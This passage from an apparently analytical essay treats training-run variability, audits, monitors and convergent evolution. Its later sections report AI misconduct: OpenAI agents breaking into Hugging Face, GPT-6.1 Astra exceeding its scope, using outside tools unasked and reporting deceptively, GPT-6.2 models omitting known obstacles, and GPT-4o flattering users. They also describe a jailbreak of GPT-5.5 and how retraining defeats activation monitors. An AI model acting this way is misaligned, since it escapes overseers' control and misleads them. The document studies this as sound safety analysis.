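CKA can also understate similarity. If one network's layer encodes u and v and another's encodes u and 10v, where u and v have equal variance, the CKA between them is 0.71. The two networks could still compute the same function, because the next layer could cancel the difference by dividing its weights on 10v by ten.

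Reports that CKA is "stable across seeds" can mean that models trained with different seeds have similar representations, or only that the layers within each model relate to one another in similar ways. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reported the second kind of stability. They trained 14-layer language models on formal logic before ordinary text and calculated the CKA between every pair of layers within each model, giving a 14 × 14 table. When they repeated the first 10 billion tokens of text training with three seeds, the tables correlated highly between seeds.

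This shows only that the layers within each model were related to one another in a similar way. Nobody compared a layer of one seed with a layer of another, so the models may still have represented the inputs differently. If one network's middle layers all represented shape and another's all represented colour, the two tables could be identical. Some agreement between the tables is guaranteed, since every layer has a CKA of 1 with itself. The three runs also appear to have started from the same logic-trained model, and if so, they leave out any variation from that first stage.

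Cheng and colleagues used CKA to compare layers between differently trained models at the end of a 100-billion-token run. Of the models given a warm-up, the logic-trained one had middle layers least similar to those of an ordinary model. But the team had only one full run of each kind. They would need a second ordinary run to show how much CKA falls when only the seed changes.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

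A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on a given input. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately while keeping almost all the fᵢ at zero. They then try to work out what each feature represents, for example by reading the texts that activate it.

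An autoencoder also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with different seeds on one fixed language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared between seeds.

The language model and the text were the same each time, so the variation came entirely from the autoencoders. This variation also affects comparisons between two language models. Suppose that 25% of features match between models trained from different seeds. If only 30% match when both autoencoders are trained on the same model, most of the mismatch would have appeared even if the two models were identical.

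A better design would follow the maltose experiment on *E. coli*, in which biologists evolved several copies of each founder. A researcher could train several autoencoders on each of several models. The differences between autoencoders trained on the same model would give a baseline for the differences between models.

A low match rate can also hide shared information. Suppose one dictionary has a separate feature for each of the five weekdays, and another has a single feature for weekdays in general. If the five directions are at right angles to each other and the general feature's direction is their average, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction. Under a strict threshold, none of these features would match, although both dictionaries describe the same part of the model's activity.

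Researchers can compare the directions of features within one model, but directions from different models are not directly comparable because the models have different neurons. Across models, researchers can instead compare which texts activate each feature. However, two features, like two neurons, can respond to the same texts and still affect the output differently.

### A map of four small models

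Wang and colleagues tried to compare the overall organisation of their four runs rather than individual parts. They estimated how each of the 16 attention heads affects the prediction of a token in its context. A head's estimate is negative if changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive estimate suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

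Each token then has a list of 16 numbers. Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a program that places tokens with similar lists near each other, to map 260,000 tokens at several stages of training.

All four runs produced a similar long, thin shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Each also developed a "spacing fin", a group of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. A cluster of these tokens broke away from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4.

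Wang and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the overall organisation is to some degree a universal result of the architecture and the data. The evidence is mostly visual, and UMAP can distort distances. They studied only seed 1 closely, and in that run a single axis, which mainly reflects a token's average value across all heads, accounts for 95% of the variation. Two maps could therefore both look long and thin without having much else in common.

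### One best representation or many

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues draw on similarities between models to propose that representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as models become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and text are like different shadows of one world, so a vision model and a language model could recover the same structure from them. They also argue that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

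They mainly measure similarity by the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that two models share. A score of 0.2, roughly the value mentioned earlier for real models, means that two out of ten neighbours match. The expected score for unrelated models with 1,000 inputs is about 0.01, so the real models are much more similar than chance would predict, though far from identical.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, accept that models learn similar representations but dispute the explanation. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, because ultraviolet patterns on flowers matter to it. Neither its vision nor ours is closer to a single correct view of the world. They argue that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals, data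 and other constraints overlap.

Researchers mainly disagree about how to interpret differences between representations. If there is one best representation, a model that departs from it is wrong or hasn't finished learning. Bosch and colleagues argue instead that many differences are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and humans have three, and each arrangement suits the animal's way of life. Most image classifiers also rely on texture more than people do. Better performance has not always made a model's activity more similar to the brain's.

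Bosch and colleagues also question how researchers chose the models to compare. Vision models usually learn from photographs that people took, sorted into categories that people named, and many have designs inspired by human vision. Their similarity to one another and to human brains may reflect these shared conditions. Similarity measures may also hide differences, because some fit many adjustable parameters to map one system onto another. Bosch and colleagues propose training models on data and goals that are much less human and checking where the similarity disappears.

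Their hypothesis does not rule out universal representations. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so every animal might represent obstacles in some form. The hypothesis is hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand which constraints matter, because they could otherwise attribute any similarity to shared constraints and any difference to differing ones.

Differences between seeds fit neither account well. Bosch and colleagues cite them as part of the evidence that representations adapt to local constraints. But runs that differ only in their seed share the same architecture, data and objective, and therefore the same constraints. Underspecification is a simpler explanation of these differences.

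### Which repetitions count as independent

Biologists face the same problem when they use convergent evolution as evidence against Gould's view that evolution is contingent. Conway Morris in effect treated each separate origin of a trait as another replay of the tape of life. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that many of these origins are not independent enough to count as replays.

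Their main example is the *Anolis* lizards that Beatty discusses. The lizards colonised separate islands, but they had inherited almost the same way of developing from egg to adult, which may have made the same body types easy to evolve each time. The repetition shows what happens when evolution starts with this kind of lizard, but leaves open whether anything similar would appear if lizards had never existed.

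Powell and Mariscal call an evolutionary repetition "Gouldian" when it occurs through selection acting repeatedly on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different. They call all other repetitions true convergence. Gould's view predicts Gouldian repetition, so such cases do not count against it.

The number of repetitions matters less than their causes. Mimicry of ants has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but every case depends on the existence of ants. A few origins in very different lineages can be better evidence. Powell and Mariscal judge a case by three properties:

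- Specificity is how detailed the shared trait is. Blubber is more specific than insulation, and a vague trait such as insulation is likely to recur under almost any view of evolution.
- Independence is how little the repetitions rely on the same inherited machinery.
- Scope is how common the conditions for the trait are. Light is common across the universe, but beetles may not be.

Image-forming eyes do well on all three. They are detailed structures that evolved separately in many lineages, and the laws of optics apply everywhere. One objection is that very different animals use the same gene, *Pax-6*, to start building an eye. Powell and Mariscal answer that this gene does not determine the features that make the eyes alike, such as the arrangement of the lens and retina. Two cases can share some machinery and still be independent if that machinery did not cause their similarity.

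### Runs with a common ancestor

When training runs with the same recipe but different seeds agree on a result, that result is robust to the seed. The shared recipe may have caused the agreement, so other recipes might not produce the same result.

| What differs between the two cases | What agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's seed | The measurement is repeatable |
| Only the model's seed | The result is robust to the seed |
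| Seed and architecture | The result does not depend on one architecture |
| Seed, architecture, data and objective | The result may hold much more widely |

The spacing fin may be a Gouldian repetition. It appeared in all four runs, but they all used the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and often treats spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that a different tokenizer could lead to different structures. Testing this would require training with another tokenizer, not just more seeds.

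A researcher who trained only networks with strong attention on clock arithmetic might have called the clock algorithm universal and never seen the pizza algorithm, no matter how many seeds they used. The abstract remainder algorithm has better support as a general solution, because the evidence for it comes from several architectures.

The same reasoning applies to large models from different companies, many of which are transformers trained on overlapping text from the internet. Finding the same representation in a hundred of them is weaker evidence of universality than finding it in a few models with little in common, just as 70 cases of ant mimicry are little evidence of what would evolve in a world without ants.

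The comparison with lizards is imperfect because lizards inherit a complete way of building a body, while a new pretraining run starts from random weights. Two pretraining runs are therefore more independent than two lizard populations in this respect. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are more like the lizard populations.

How independent the training runs need to be depends on the claim. A developer who plans to retrain with the same recipe only needs to know whether a property persists when the seed changes. A claim about all capable models needs evidence from training recipes that share as little as possible.

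## Studying a frontier training run that happens once

OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. If all those GPUs ran at once, a month of training would take about 72 million GPU-hours, roughly as much as 63,000 of the 3-billion-weight runs described earlier.

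A developer has little reason to spend that much twice. A second run with a new seed would show how much depended on chance, but it would probably produce a model about as capable as the first. The same GPUs could train a better one. The answer would also come late, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about eleven weeks after the original.

### Unaffordable and impossible

Another obstacle, besides cost, is that people intervene in large runs while they are under way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI then paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, isolated its systems more strictly and strengthened its alignment requirements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that after a later pause, OpenAI resumed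 training its most capable models only once it had cut off their internet access.

The staff made these decisions in response to particular events, and a repeat of the training would have different ones. The problem that made them change course might never appear, or another might. The recipe for such a run therefore includes the staff's judgement, which nobody can hold fixed. If the model learned from live websites or users' reactions, nobody can restore those conditions either.

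Most of the other obstacles are financial. Unlike palaeontologists studying the Cambrian, developers can restart the process they study from a saved checkpoint, and they keep logs of the loss and other measurements. On deterministic hardware, restarting from the last checkpoint can also recover later states that nobody saved. Rerunning the last 5% of training costs about a twentieth as much as repeating the whole run, so questions about the end of training are much cheaper to answer than questions about the beginning.

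### How geologists explain single events

Geologists and palaeontologists often have to explain an event that happened once. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher Carol Cleland defends their methods against the view that historical research is inferior because it can't test its hypotheses in a controlled laboratory.

Historical researchers start with traces, the present effects of past events, and several hypotheses that might explain them. They then look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun. In her later essay *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, she describes this as evidence showing that one hypothesis explains everything known so far better than its rivals do.

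The extinction of the dinosaurs is a good example. Scientists had proposed many causes, including a changing climate, volcanic eruptions and an impact from space. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in many meteorites. Geologists later found quartz grains in the same layer that had been damaged in a way that takes enormous pressure, and then a buried crater of the right age in Mexico. A changing climate would not explain any of these finds. They established that there had been an impact, but researchers needed further evidence to show that it had killed the dinosaurs, such as how suddenly species disappear from the rocks.

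In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland justifies the method with the philosopher David Lewis's asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many more effects than anyone needs to infer that it happened. A volcano scatters ash over a huge area, and a geologist can recognise the eruption from a small part of the ash. Predicting the eruption is harder, because one missing condition can prevent it.

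Derek Turner, who objected to the word "unpredictability" in the debate about Gould, is more pessimistic. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, a review of a book by the philosopher Adrian Currie, Miyake credits Turner with arguing that historical scientists are at a disadvantage because they can't manipulate what they study. A physicist can't see an electron but can fire one at a target, while a palaeontologist can't experiment on a living dinosaur.

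Turner also argues that theories about the past often explain how evidence disappeared, whereas theories in physics often suggest new ways to detect things. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, since skin and pigment seldom fossilise. In 2010, however, researchers inferred the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from the shapes of microscopic pigment structures in their fossils. Some of the evidence had survived without anyone knowing how to use it, though for most dinosaurs it still seems to be gone.

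Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, accepts that Cleland describes much of geology well, but points out that important kinds of research don't involve searching for a smoking gun. For instance, researchers studying how often mass extinctions happen need to find a pattern across many events rather than explain a single one.

Currie is more optimistic than Turner. *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), a summary of his book from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes historical scientists as "methodological omnivores", who use whatever techniques they can. One of its examples is an extinct platypus that palaeontologists described from a single fossil tooth. They already knew a good deal about other platypuses, living and extinct, so they could compare the teeth and estimate that the animal was about a metre long, roughly twice the size of the living species.

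### Training records as traces

A checkpoint is a much better trace than a fossil because it is the model itself as it was at that moment, not just its remains. Researchers can give it tests that nobody had thought of during training. Turner's first argument mostly fails for training runs, because researchers can manipulate the past states they have saved.

His argument about lost evidence still applies. Developers may delete checkpoints to save storage, or keep only a few of the answers a model gave during reinforcement learning, and staff may not write down why they changed a setting. Training itself also erases some evidence. For example, weight decay can remove traces of the starting weights.

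Each historical method has a rough counterpart in training:

| Method | Counterpart in training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading traces | Testing checkpoints and studying logs | Developers keep only some of the records |
| Building scale models | Training small models with many seeds | Some faults appear only in larger models |
| Comparing natural experiments | Comparing models from different developers | Many things differ at once, and the training data overlap |
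| Replaying from a saved state (impossible for the deep past) | Restarting from a checkpoint | The restart can't vary anything before the checkpoint |

The methods are most convincing when combined, as with Currie's platypus. Suppose a model begins to lie shortly after its developer adds new training examples. The timing could be a coincidence. If small models also lie more when they train on those examples, coincidence is less likely, although the large model's lying might have a different cause. If several restarts without the examples then produce honest models, and several restarts with them produce models that lie, there is little doubt that the examples caused the lying.

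### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but praised the next one, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

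The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.6 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning will make it more common.

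This history is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the evidence it published does not rule out the alternatives. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so a model with only one of the changes might already have been sycophantic without anyone noticing. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

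If OpenAI kept the separate versions, it could still test them for sycophancy. A fuller experiment would train a model on each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, and repeat each with several seeds. Three seeds would mean 24 runs, but only of the stages after pretraining. Several seeds are necessary because some fine-tuning recipes produce a badly behaved model in only a fraction of runs. OpenAI does not mention any repeats in its account. Still, a reward for answers that users like should favour flattery whatever the seed, so the recipe is a more likely cause than chance.

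### Goblins in the training data

In a stranger but better documented case, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of all mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of all responses, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. If the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the word should have spread fairly evenly across responses. Cleland says that hypotheses about past events succeed by explaining puzzling associations like this one between goblins and the Nerdy personality.

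The Nerdy personality came with written instructions to use language playfully, which partly explained the association. OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is close to conclusive evidence that the reward encouraged the creature mentions, since neither an internet fashion nor the written instructions would lead anyone to expect that result.

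The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins also spread to other answers. OpenAI found that they rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. It suggests that the models' own answers mentioning goblins then became examples for later fine-tuning. It found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

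The habit appeared in several models, but they were not independent, so this is weaker evidence than usual that the recipe was responsible. If later models learned from the answers of earlier ones, they could also have inherited an accident, much as the *Anolis* lizards on separate islands inherited the same way of developing. A reward for creature metaphors might produce some creature under nearly every seed, while the preference for goblins over badgers might have come from a single run. Repeating a run with only that reward removed would test the reward's role directly, but OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

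### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

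Its predecessor had done well on a related test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond it in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

At least three things could have gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. The recipe for its later training might reliably produce models that overstep. This run of the recipe might have turned out badly by chance. Or the base model from pretraining might already have tended to overstep.

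One bad model isn't enough to tell whether the recipe was faulty or the run was unlucky. Suppose that a faulty recipe produces an overstepping model in 90% of runs and a sound recipe does so in 10%. If half of all recipes are faulty, there is a 90% chance that a bad model came from a faulty recipe. If only one recipe in ten is faulty, the chance is 50%. In the second case, a bad model from another run with a new seed would raise the chance to 90%, and a good one would lower it to 10%. OpenAI has not announced a repeat run.

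Some public clues point to the training recipe as the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its scope. If OpenAI had rewarded persistence more strongly, models trained that way would tend to overstep their scope whatever the seed. But Jain was describing a general difficulty, not identifying the cause, which OpenAI said it would investigate.

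Engadget also reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, so OpenAI seems to think that later training can fix the problem. The base model could still be the cause, since OpenAI would have a reason to keep it anyway. Replacing it would be far more expensive than correcting it.

Related models give mixed evidence. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the same week it shelved Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. OpenAI says that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). If all three GPT-6.1 models had the same recipe, this would be evidence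 against a fault in the recipe. But OpenAI may have trained them differently. GPT-5.6 may also be a low standard, given how often GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped, so Terra could improve on its predecessor and still behave worse than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a new version of Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's review of the safety report, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault, and seeing it in two more models suggests a lasting cause rather than one unlucky run. As with the goblins, though, the models may have inherited it from a shared base model or shared training data. The blogger wanted OpenAI to be more curious about why some scores had worsened.

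GPT-6.2 Astra is not a repeat of GPT-6.1 Astra either. OpenAI had cut off internet access in training by the time it resumed training, and it often changes much more between versions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. If GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, that could be due to a better recipe or a luckier run.

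The clues suggest that the recipe is more likely to be at fault than the run, mainly because of the conflict between persistence and restraint and because incomplete reporting appeared again in GPT-6.2. But none of them is enough to distinguish a bad recipe from a bad run. Bloomberg's report on the November launch repeats Jain's description of the problem without giving a cause.

### What only OpenAI could find out

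OpenAI could learn much more from its own records. It could run its scope and honesty tests on saved checkpoints from GPT-6.1 Astra's later training to see when the behaviour became worse. If that happened just after a change in the tasks or rewards, the change would be the most likely cause. OpenAI could also examine the rewards, as it did for the goblins, by checking whether answers in which the model overstepped had scored higher than answers to the same task in which it stopped and asked for permission.

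The best test would be a partial replay, in which OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning from the same base model with several new seeds. If only some of the new models overstepped, chance would have played a part. If nearly all of them did, the cause would be the recipe for that stage or the base model. OpenAI could distinguish between these two by applying the same reinforcement learning to a different base model. To learn whether another pretraining run would have produced a base model without the tendency, it would have to pretrain again or rely on smaller models.

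Outsiders can't do any of this. They can test the models that OpenAI releases, but they never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, and they don't know the recipes of its relatives or how many runs OpenAI tried before choosing one to release. If half of a recipe's runs overstep and a developer does three runs, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one won't. The developer can release that one, and the public will have no sign that the recipe fails half the time.

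## What an audit of one trained model can establish

An audit of one trained model can support the claim that the model has a certain property, such as staying within the scope of its tasks. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the training recipe produces models with that property. OpenAI made a claim about one model when it said that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet the company's bar. The claim that this kind of reinforcement learning makes models exceed the scope of their tasks would be about a recipe, and so would also cover models that nobody has trained yet.

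An auditor can test the claim about the model without training anything, but the tests must resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways once staff began using it, ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

### How much a clean record rules out

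If a recipe produces a flawed model in a fraction p of its runs, n independent runs all turn out sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value above which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
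|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean run therefore rules out only recipes that almost always fail. The 95% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A developer may have good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, but those reasons have to come from something other than the single run.

The same formula works for a claim about one model if n counts test questions instead of runs. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for questions of that kind is 0.1%. Most other runs of the recipe could still fail badly, and an auditor would have to test more runs to rule that out.

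Adding testers or snapshots from the same training run doesn't show what a different seed would have produced. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o before its launch, using snapshots from different stages of training. If those snapshots came from one run, they were still a sample of one for judging how models vary across seeds.

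The table also assumes that the audit never misses a flaw. If it catches 80% of flawed models, and misses are independent, we must divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 26% to 32% for ten runs. A single run gives no bound, because even if the recipe flawed every model, one model in five would still pass. And if the audit cannot detect some kind of flaw, more runs will not reveal it.

### A retrained model that passes

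Suppose an audit catches 80% of flawed models and never raises a false alarm. A developer trains a model that fails the audit, then retrains with a new seed, and the new model passes.

If each run is independently flawed with probability 20%, the first model's audit result has no bearing on the second model. The probability that the second model is flawed but passes the audit is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that it is sound and passes is 0.8. If it passes, the chance that it is flawed is therefore 0.04/0.84, or 4.8%.

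Now suppose the recipe produces a flawed model either on every run or on none. The first model failed the audit, and the audit gives no false alarms, so every model is flawed. The second model must therefore be flawed too, and the audit missed it.

Real recipes can lie anywhere between these cases. Let q be the chance that a retrained model has the flaw, given that the first one had it. After a pass, the chance that the retrained model is flawed is

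0.2q / (1 − 0.8q)

| Chance that a retrained model shares the flaw | Chance that it is flawed after passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% |

Every row has the same audit and the same result, and the rows differ only in how contingent the flaw is. A developer who has no estimate of q therefore can't interpret the pass.

The direct way to estimate q is to retrain the model with new seeds, and the result depends heavily on the flaw. Retraining McCoy and colleagues' BERT models with a new seed might have improved their performance on sentences with subject and object swapped, but it would not have fixed their failure on passive sentences.

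The value of q also depends on what the developer keeps from the first run. If GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to overstep came from its base model, which OpenAI plans to reuse, q will be higher than it would be after a fresh pretraining run.

A developer who retrains until a model passes can also be fooled. If the recipe produces a flawed model on every run, the chance that at least one of five models passes this audit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If only one passes, readers of its audit need to know that the other four failed. If flaws were independent between runs, those failures wouldn't matter, and the chance that the passing model is flawed would still be 4.8%.

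Passing the audit is weaker evidence if the developer trained the new model on the cases that the old one failed, because the model may learn to handle those cases and keep the underlying fault. If this halves the audit's catch rate to 40%, the chance that a model that passes still has the fault rises from 4.8% to 13%. This is a good reason to keep some tests away from the people who do the training.

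### The objection that only the deployed model matters

Users meet one model. If it works, it's fair to ask why anyone should care what other seeds would have produced.

Certified robustness varied enormously between Le and Cao's digit networks. They consider the objection that, because a verifier proves something about one specific network, a developer could train ten and keep the most robust. They reply that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the test results, which is unsound. They add that a huge gain from changing only the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task.

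Neither reply undermines the proof, which holds however the developer chose the network, though Le and Cao cite a benchmark on which rounding errors made 3% of verification tools' verdicts wrong. The replies apply when somebody extends the result to images the verifier didn't examine. In one of the Mars frost tests, the networks' scores on two halves of the images had a correlation of 0.31. Assuming equal spreads, a network chosen for scoring nine points above average on one half would score only about three points above average on the other. Testing the network on new images would reveal most of this shortfall.

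A better answer to the objection is that other runs are evidence about the deployed one whenever the audit is imperfect. Suppose a model has passed the audit with the 80% catch rate. If half the runs of its recipe are flawed, the chance that this model is flawed is 17%. If only one run in fifty is flawed, the chance for the same model is 0.4%. An audit that caught every flaw would make both figures zero, and the objection would then be right, but nobody has such an audit for the behavior of a large language model.

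### Which model the audit covered

A claim about the deployed model also requires a test of the version that users get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where this didn't happen. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own tests showed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the institute could not properly test that version. Its audit had established that an earlier configuration was weak, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claims about the released one.

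An audit's results apply in full only to an exact copy of the audited weights, run the same way. A new training run is the clearest case for a new audit, but changes that look minor can matter too. Kishino and colleagues' comparisons suggest that storing a model's weights in 8 bits can change its predictions more than a new seed does, so a compressed version of an audited model needs some testing of its own.

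Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports under EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. A weakness of this arrangement is that a developer finds out whether capabilities have changed by testing the model again.

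Parts of an audit remain useful after retraining. A review of the training data or the program that assigns rewards is still valid if neither has changed, because both are part of the training recipe. The auditor can also reuse the tests, provided nobody has trained a model on them.

### Circuits and monitors in a new run

Findings about a model's internals transfer less well to other runs, especially when the findings are specific. In many runs, the clock-arithmetic networks placed numbers on circles, but in few did they use frequency 17. The attention head that Rivière and Trott looked for was not always in the same layer. An auditor who looked for a harmful circuit only where an earlier run had it, and found nothing, would therefore learn very little. The auditor can reuse the search procedure but has to run it again on the new model.

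This affects safeguards already in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI uses to inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. A very crude classifier might raise an alarm whenever neuron 1's activation exceeds 5. After a new pretraining run, neuron 2 might carry the same information, or a hundred neurons might share it. The alarm would then miss real problems or sound for no reason, and the developer would have to refit the classifier and check it on known cases.

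Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model is less disruptive, since it seems to leave neurons in their original order, as it did in Juneja and colleagues' BERT models. A classifier has a fair chance of still working after that kind of update, though a developer shouldn't assume it will.

### Test models with deliberate flaws

One way to measure the 80% catch rate is to train models to have a known flaw, give them to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it.

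If the auditors find eight of ten flaws, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In the retraining example with independent flaws, the 4.8% chance could then be anything from below 1% to about 12%. If all ten test models were built from one pretrained model, the catch rate might also differ for models from another pretraining run.

Researchers normally keep only the test models in which the flaw took hold, as Africa and Mani did when they left out models that had failed to learn the bad behaviour. This selection over-represents strong flaws, and an audit that finds them may miss milder ones. Accidental flaws may also look different inside the model from deliberately trained ones, and it isn't clear which would be easier to find. The catch rate is therefore best treated as a measurement on one kind of flaw in one family of models.

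### Choosing between equally accurate models

When a model is used to decide who gets a loan, the existence of other equally good models also matters ethically. In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Black, Raghavan and Barocas see this as both an opportunity and a problem.

A developer can choose a fairer model without giving up accuracy. Suppose two lending models are each right about 90% of applicants. One wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy women and 5% of creditworthy men, and the other wrongly rejects 10% of each. A bank that uses the first can't defend the gap as necessary for accuracy. Black and colleagues argue that developers who select on accuracy alone may accept such gaps needlessly. They also warn that a developer could intentionally discriminate by picking the model that is worse for some group, and hide this by pointing to the model's high accuracy.

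If a developer trains 50 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, the gap probably looks that small partly because of luck on the test set, as with the high accuracy of Jordan's best-scoring networks. The developer needs new data to find out how large the gap really is.

If a lender's model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the lender can't justify the rejection just by saying that its model is accurate. Black and colleagues call this a crisis in justifiability.

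Using a single fixed model seems defensible for one bank. Any lender has to draw a line somewhere, and applicants near it will always be a little unlucky. The model at least treats identical applications identically, which a group of loan officers may not. The bad luck is harder to accept when many banks use the same model. Suppose 40% of the runs of a training recipe would reject a certain applicant. If ten banks share one run, the chance that they all reject the applicant is 40%, compared with 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand, if each bank uses an independent run.

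Training several models and taking a majority vote makes the outcome depend less on the seed. For that same applicant, a vote of 11 models lowers the chance of rejection from 40% to about 25%, and a vote of 101 lowers it to about 2%. Voting can't help when the runs split evenly on an applicant, so a bank might send those cases to a person. Voting also can't show what a different training recipe with equal accuracy would have decided.

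An audit of the bank's one model can establish its error rates for each group. The bank would have to retrain the model with different seeds to tell a rejected applicant whether the decision depended on the seed.

### What current rules assess

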